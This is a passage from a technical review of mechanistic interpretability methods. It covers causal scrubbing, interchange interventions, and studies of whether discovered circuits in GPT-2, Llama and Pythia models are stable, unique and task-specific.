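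A false hypothesis can also bring in information that the model lacks. In an example from Redwood Research, a model must guess one bit of a number's hash, which it cannot compute. In easy rounds, a right answer scores 2 and a wrong one −1, so the model guesses. In hard rounds, a right answer scores 10 and a wrong one −20, so it outputs "I don't know" and scores 0. If easy and hard rounds are equally common, its average score is 0.25. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model outputs its guess in easy rounds and the correct answer in hard ones. Scrubbing may then replace a hard round with an easy one in which the model's guess happened to match the hard round's correct answer. This raises the average score to 2.625, which could hide the damage from omitting useful components elsewhere.

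At the other extreme, a hypothesis can pass because it permits no replacements. Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, describe an interpretation graph with a node for every component, in which each node stores all the information it receives. Every difference between inputs then counts as important, so the network runs normally and the hypothesis recovers 100% without explaining anything. A milder version of the problem arises when a single node stands for "sorts the list", because a pass cannot show which sorting algorithm the network uses.

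Chan and colleagues recognised from the start that causal scrubbing would not reject every false hypothesis. In reply to Scheurer and colleagues, one of the method's developers suggested treating scrubbing as a way to calculate a strong prediction from a hypothesis. A failed prediction is evidence against the hypothesis, but a false hypothesis can still lead to a correct prediction.

To fix this, Chan and colleagues propose letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis. Each added detail rules out some replacements, and if the score changes considerably, the original hypothesis had omitted something important. In the example with two heads, the adversary could add the helpful head. Researchers would then scrub only the harmful one, and the loss would fall by 0.3, exposing the cancellation. The adversary could also require the parts of head 2.1's input to be sampled together. Chan and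 colleagues had not worked out how to combine two hypotheses whose graphs are incompatible, or how to reward specific explanations.

Intermediate scores are harder to interpret than passes. A few months after publication, one co-author wrote of such results, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The co-author would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%, but could not tell whether lower scores meant that an explanation was mostly right or basically useless, and proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail. In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, also a co-author and possibly the same one, doubted that faithful explanations of realistic models were feasible at all, and so considered measuring faithfulness less important.

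### Comparison with interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing tests whether supposedly irrelevant changes leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Interchange interventions, which are central to Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction, can also test whether relevant changes alter the behaviour as predicted. A researcher patches an activation in the network, makes the corresponding change in the simpler algorithm, and compares the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the outputs match.

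Suppose the simpler algorithm checks whether either of two numbers is greater than 3, and the input is (1, 2), so the answer is no. Replacing the first check's result with its result on (5, 1) changes the algorithm's answer to yes, so the network's answer should change too. Causal scrubbing would never make this replacement, because the first check gives different results on the two inputs.

This difference allows scrubbing to accept a hypothesis that includes a component with no effect on the output. Suppose heads P and Q both detect whether a number is greater than 3, but the output depends only on P. A false hypothesis says that the network outputs yes only if both heads do. Scrubbing replaces each head's activation with one from an input that gives the same result, so the output never changes and the hypothesis passes. An interchange intervention that changes only Q from yes to no exposes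 the error, because the hypothesised algorithm then outputs no while the network still outputs yes.

Scrubbing can catch an omission that a simple interchange test misses. Let W be 0 or 1, with N = W and Y = W·N, and suppose a hypothesis claims that Y depends directly on W and that N is irrelevant. An interchange test that intervenes only on W also changes N, so Y always takes the predicted value. The test would find the error only if the researcher also intervened on N. Scrubbing draws N from an unrelated input, so when W is 1 and N is 0, Y becomes 0 instead of the predicted 1.

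Chan and colleagues considered adding tests in which the behaviour should change, but were concerned that such interventions could push a model so far outside its normal range that a correct hypothesis would fail. Independent draws carry a similar risk, as the example with M₁ = 1 and M₂ = −1 shows. Jenner and colleagues conclude that each method accepts some explanations that the other rejects, and leave open whether the strictest possible test is the best. If a network averages the results of two copies of a mechanism, an explanation that describes only one copy may be enough to predict the network's answers on ordinary inputs, but not what happens when someone intervenes on the other copy.

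## Whether a reported circuit is stable and unique

A reported circuit is stable if the search would return it again on another sample of prompts, and unique if no other circuit passes the same faithfulness test. A circuit can have either property without the other. In the OR network, where Y = max(M₁, M₂), a circuit containing only M₁ and a circuit containing only M₂ both reproduce the output perfectly. A search that always tries to remove M₁ first will return M₂ every time, so its result is stable but not unique. Even if only one circuit would pass on the full population of prompts, a search on small samples may return a different circuit each time.

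### Effects on one prompt and on average

A component's effect can be computed exactly for a single pair of prompts, but a claim about a task concerns the average effect over many pairs. If a head raises the logit difference by 2 on half of the pairs and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its average effect is 0, the same as that of a head that does nothing. Circuit searches usually average each component's score over prompts before ranking components by absolute value, so they would discard this head. Averaging the absolute values instead would give it a score of 2, but would also give a positive score to a head with small, erratic effects.

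Even a precisely estimated average effect may describe few of the individual pairs. Suppose a head's effect averages 0.02 over 1,000 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.26. The 95% confidence interval for the average is about 0.02 ± 0.016, but the standard deviation is 13 times the average.

The standard deviation doesn't show whether the effects have opposite signs. If the effects were normally distributed, about 47% of the pairs would have a negative effect. But the average and standard deviation would be the same if the head had an effect of 3.4 on 0.6% of the pairs and no effect on the rest. Researchers have to look at the whole distribution to tell these cases apart.

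Averages also hide mechanisms that matter only on rare prompts, such as those behind IOI errors. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-2 small made only 225 such errors on 26,000 prompts, and the hand-found circuit reproduced 14.2% of them. Adding 63 pairs of a head and a token position to the circuit raised that share to 75.1%, while the circuit's agreement with the model on prompts the model answered correctly fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

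### Resampling the prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats circuit discovery as an estimation problem. Each edge has a score on each pair of prompts, Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a), which is the negative of the total indirect effect. The target is the edge's average score over the population of pairs. Researchers estimate this average from a sample, then use a selection rule to turn the estimates into a circuit.

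They first computed the exact score of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the average. When they approximated the scores with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the average, so the approximation is less consistent from prompt to prompt. EAP's scores were generally smaller than the exact ones, but that doesn't explain the difference, because scaling the scores down would have shrunk the average and the standard deviation by the same factor.

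The average can still be reliable despite this variation. The standard error of an average over n independent prompts is the standard deviation divided by √n. With 1,000 prompts, it is 1.6% of the average if the standard deviation is half the average, and 3.2% if the two are equal. But even errors this small can change which edges the selection rule includes in the circuit. If two edges near the cutoff have averages that differ by 1%, the errors can reverse their order, and many of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges may lie close to the cutoff.

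Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits change when the dataset is resampled. For each combination of model and task, they ran EAP-IG, the integrated-gradients version of EAP, on 100 bootstrap datasets. Each was drawn from the original dataset with replacement, so some prompts were repeated and others left out. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index would share about 72% of their edges.

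The table shows some of the results behind this average. Disagreement is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Model | Task | Jaccard index | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 8% |
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 0.67 | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Subject–verb agreement | 0.66 | 80% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Later year | 0.42 | 21% |
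| Llama-3.2-1B | IOI | 0.39 | 66% |

The Llama circuits for IOI and agreement mostly fail to reproduce the model's answers, so their instability is weak evidence about whether a working circuit would be stable. Some circuits were also so small that a few differing edges can lower the Jaccard index substantially. In the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model, different settings gave IOI circuits of 3 to 12 edges, and two six-edge circuits that share four edges have an index of only 0.5. The year task provides stronger evidence of instability, because its circuits gave the model's answer on 79% of prompts and still overlapped by only 0.42.

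Circuits were more stable across newly generated datasets (average Jaccard index 0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799) than under bootstrapping. New samples should vary at least as much as bootstrap samples, so the datasets probably differed in other ways. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, disagreement with the model was 66% under bootstrapping but 15% with the new datasets.

Méloux and colleagues also varied the scoring method, the selection rule and other settings together on the year task in GPT-2 small. Across 330 circuits, 464 edges appeared at least once, 231 in at least 10% of the circuits, and only seven in more than 80%. They acknowledge that a measure giving more weight to important edges might reveal a stable core. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples, a standard that GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, at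 0.67, would not meet.

### A more accurate score

Part of the instability may come from how EAP-IG scores edges. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a replacement called conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP). Like EAP-IG, it calculates gradients at several steps between the two prompts, but it combines them differently:

EAP-IG = (total change in the activation) × (average gradient)

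CEAP = sum over steps of (change in the activation during the step) × (gradient at that step).

Suppose an input x moves from 0 to 1 and the output is the sum of two branches. The first has activation u = x² and contributes u², while the second has activation v = x and contributes 0.8v. Patching the first branch changes the output by 1, and patching the second changes it by 0.8. With many steps, EAP-IG scores the first branch 0.67 and the second 0.8, which reverses their order. CEAP scores them 1 and 0.8. Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by their patching effects, and that EAP-IG does not always do so.

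The proof concerns accuracy rather than stability, since in the example EAP-IG would give the same wrong order every time. Wu and colleagues tested stability on four models and three tasks by drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000. Across these sets, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and they were comparably faithful.

Circuits still depended on wording despite a better score. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Since people can phrase a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues suggest that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. In transformers trained to have fewer nonzero weights, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits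 for different tasks.

They consider a third kind of variation mostly harmless: a circuit's faithfulness can differ enormously between prompts, even if researchers find a separate circuit for each one. For one agreement prompt, a 31-edge circuit missed the total effect by 27%, but some larger circuits missed it by about 80 times its size. This usually happens because the total effect is close to zero. If the total effect is 0.01 and the circuit's effect is 0.21, the error is 20 times the total effect, although the gap in probability is only 0.2. Prompts with small total effects tended to have smaller gaps before normalisation.

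### Hypothesis tests for a given circuit

Resampling tests whether a search would find the same circuit again. Another approach takes a circuit as given and tests whether it has the properties researchers attribute to it. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues proposed such tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), for the properties that Li and Subramani list as sufficiency, necessity and minimality. A statistical test needs a null hypothesis, the claim that the data might contradict. For these three properties, a natural null hypothesis compares the circuit with chance:

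- Sufficiency: the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour no better than a random circuit of the same size.
- Necessity: removing the circuit does no more damage than removing a random set of the same size.
- Minimality: removing a particular edge from the circuit matters no more than removing an irrelevant edge that someone added at random.

Rejecting any of these null hypotheses is evidence for the circuit. A stricter test uses the null hypothesis that the circuit performs as well as the full model. Rejecting that hypothesis is evidence against the circuit, but failing to reject it may only mean that the sample was too small.

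Later studies made comparisons of this kind. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and the circuit always performed best. A random set would come first out of 101 only about 1% of the time. But this is a weak test, because random edges may not connect the input to the output. The paper also notes that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity.

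To test necessity, Li and Subramani removed the components that recurred across a task's prompts and, for comparison, a random set with the same mix of heads and MLPs. Removing the recurring components clearly reduced accuracy more on five of six tasks, but not on Boolean logic.

A correct circuit can fail one of these tests. In the OR network, a circuit containing only M₁ is sufficient and minimal, but it isn't necessary, because M₂ gives the same output without it. A circuit containing both mediators is sufficient and necessary but not minimal, because removing either one doesn't change the output. No circuit passes all three tests, although we know exactly how the network works.

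### Counting explanations in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possibility, to find out how many circuits can pass the same test. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways.

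In the first search, Méloux and colleagues started with circuits. They tried deleting every possible combination of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that still answered perfectly. They then went through each circuit layer by layer, listing every way to divide a neuron's activations into 0 and 1 so that the neuron acts as a logic gate on the neurons feeding it. The circuits had 45,543 such interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

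The second search started with algorithms. XOR can be built from AND, OR and NOT in 56 ways within the depth the researchers allowed, and in this example they tested two by hand. For each, they looked for groups of neurons that could represent the algorithm's intermediate values, and tested these groups with interchange interventions. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different assignments to neurons.

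Larger networks had more explanations, and no network had exactly one. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. The number fell as networks were trained on more logic gates at once, up to about four gates. The last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

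These counts overstate the number of rival mechanisms. The XOR search didn't require circuits to be minimal, so a perfect circuit and the same circuit with a harmless extra connection count as two. It also tested circuits only by their outputs on ordinary inputs. Testing necessity as well would exclude some circuits, but the second search still found more than one explanation under the stricter standard of interchange interventions. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

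They call this a failure of "identifiability", meaning that more than one explanation meets a fixed standard of validity. In mediation theory, an effect is not identified if the available data and assumptions leave its value undetermined. Several explanations can be valid even when every effect is identified. In the OR network, for example, a researcher can compute every effect of M₁ and M₂ exactly, yet three circuits reproduce the output: M₁ alone, M₂ alone and both together. More experiments of the same kind would not reduce that number, because all three circuits meet the standard. Researchers would have to change the standard to get a single answer.

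In their later variance study, Méloux and colleagues distinguish non-uniqueness from instability. A reported circuit may change because several explanations are valid, but sampling noise or a poor approximation could produce the same pattern.

### Different circuits with a shared core

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits with different edges also work differently. In its main task, a model reads five random words, a target word and ten distractors, then sees the first five words again and must produce the target. The rule doesn't depend on the words, so the researchers could vary word frequency without changing the task. They used ACDC to find circuits in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they used four bands of word frequency and a mixture of all four, with three independent datasets for each condition.

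Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. The fourth column of the table gives the share of a full circuit's accuracy that remains when only the edges found in all five conditions are kept. For the last column, the researchers added the edges found in only one condition to the shared edges, then divided the average gain in accuracy on the other conditions by the gain on the condition where they were found.

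| Pythia model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Accuracy with shared edges only | Gain elsewhere relative to own condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 81% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 93% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 96% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 97% |

Edges found in only one condition helped almost as much elsewhere, which suggests they were not specialised for that condition. Only 1–2% of them appeared in all three circuits from their own condition, so most seem to reflect chance in the search rather than a response to word frequency. By another measure of importance, these edges typically ranked at or beyond the cutoff for inclusion, while the shared edges ranked well inside it.

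The edges shared by all five conditions were not enough on their own, especially in the largest model. But edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Interchangeable edges could explain the difference. In the OR network, one search may keep M₁ and another M₂, and the edges common to both circuits cannot produce the output. A majority rule can still include an edge that is absent from some of the circuits.

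Removing a whole circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits, and to at most 0.44% for the others. In the OR network, by contrast, M₂ would still have done the task after M₁ was removed. The Pythia models therefore don't seem to contain a second complete circuit outside the first, though they could contain alternative routes that share some essential edges with the first.

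Researchers can easily miss these differences if they evaluate components instead of edges. In the largest model, the core's accuracy rose by 85 percentage points when its components kept all their outgoing connections instead of only the selected edges. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement also found that circuits with different edges worked almost equally well across word frequencies, and that the edges found in most conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

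### Consistency and specificity

A stable core doesn't have to be specific to the task. For each of their six tasks, Li and Subramani scored every component on each prompt and kept the top 10%. They defined the task's circuit as the components kept on at least half of the prompts. They repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons. The table gives the results with EAP-IG. The last column shows how many more percentage points accuracy on a task fell when they removed its own circuit instead of another task's.

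| Unit | Median share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task circuit | Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent across a task's prompts, but removing a task's circuit hurt performance on other tasks nearly as much as on that task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. The consistency therefore seems to come partly from components that the model needs for many tasks. Neuron circuits were much more task-specific, but few of their neurons recurred across a task's prompts.

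Li and Subramani found that circuits differed more between scoring methods than between tasks. They compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from layer to layer. For the same task, the two methods' component circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. A circuit can therefore look stable across prompts because one method keeps selecting the same components.

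The shared core in the Pythia models contained a disproportionate number of previous-token heads and, in the three largest models, of induction heads, which fits the standard account of copying. But recovering accuracy on the copying task doesn't show how much of the core is also necessary for other tasks.

### Several mechanisms or several descriptions

Comparing the edges of two circuits found on different prompts cannot show whether the model uses different mechanisms. A better test is to run each circuit on the prompts used to find the other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* checked this test on small transformers that had learned two rules. One rule was to copy a token from the prompt, and the other was to recall an answer memorised in training. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated which rule to use.

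Before searching for circuits, the researchers verified that the two rules relied on different parts of the network. In six models, removing the later attention heads damaged copying but not recall, while removing the later MLPs did the opposite. Circuits for different rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits for the same rule. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they exist, at least in small networks built to have them.

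The same comparison would help interpret the template groups found by Wu and colleagues. Near-zero overlap between the two groups' circuits suggests two mechanisms but doesn't establish them. In one case, Wu and colleagues tried to encourage plural verbs on one prompt with a circuit from another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. Repeating this test across many pairs of templates would show whether circuits fail to transfer between the two groups but not within them.

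Transfer tests cannot distinguish two mechanisms that work on the same prompts, because both circuits would pass. Researchers would have to remove each circuit alone and then both together. If the behaviour survives removing either circuit but not both, the model has two routes that can replace each other. If removing either circuit destroys the behaviour, they share something essential or depend on each other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes the differences between its circuits to noise in the search and to several small subgraphs that do the same job. It leaves open whether the models also have independent routes, because testing this requires removing several circuits together.

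Researchers can test rival algorithms with an intervention for which they predict different outputs. If one explanation of the XOR network assigns a role to a neuron that another treats as irrelevant, changing that neuron can show that one of them is wrong. If they predict the same output under every intervention, they may be two descriptions of the same computation. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.
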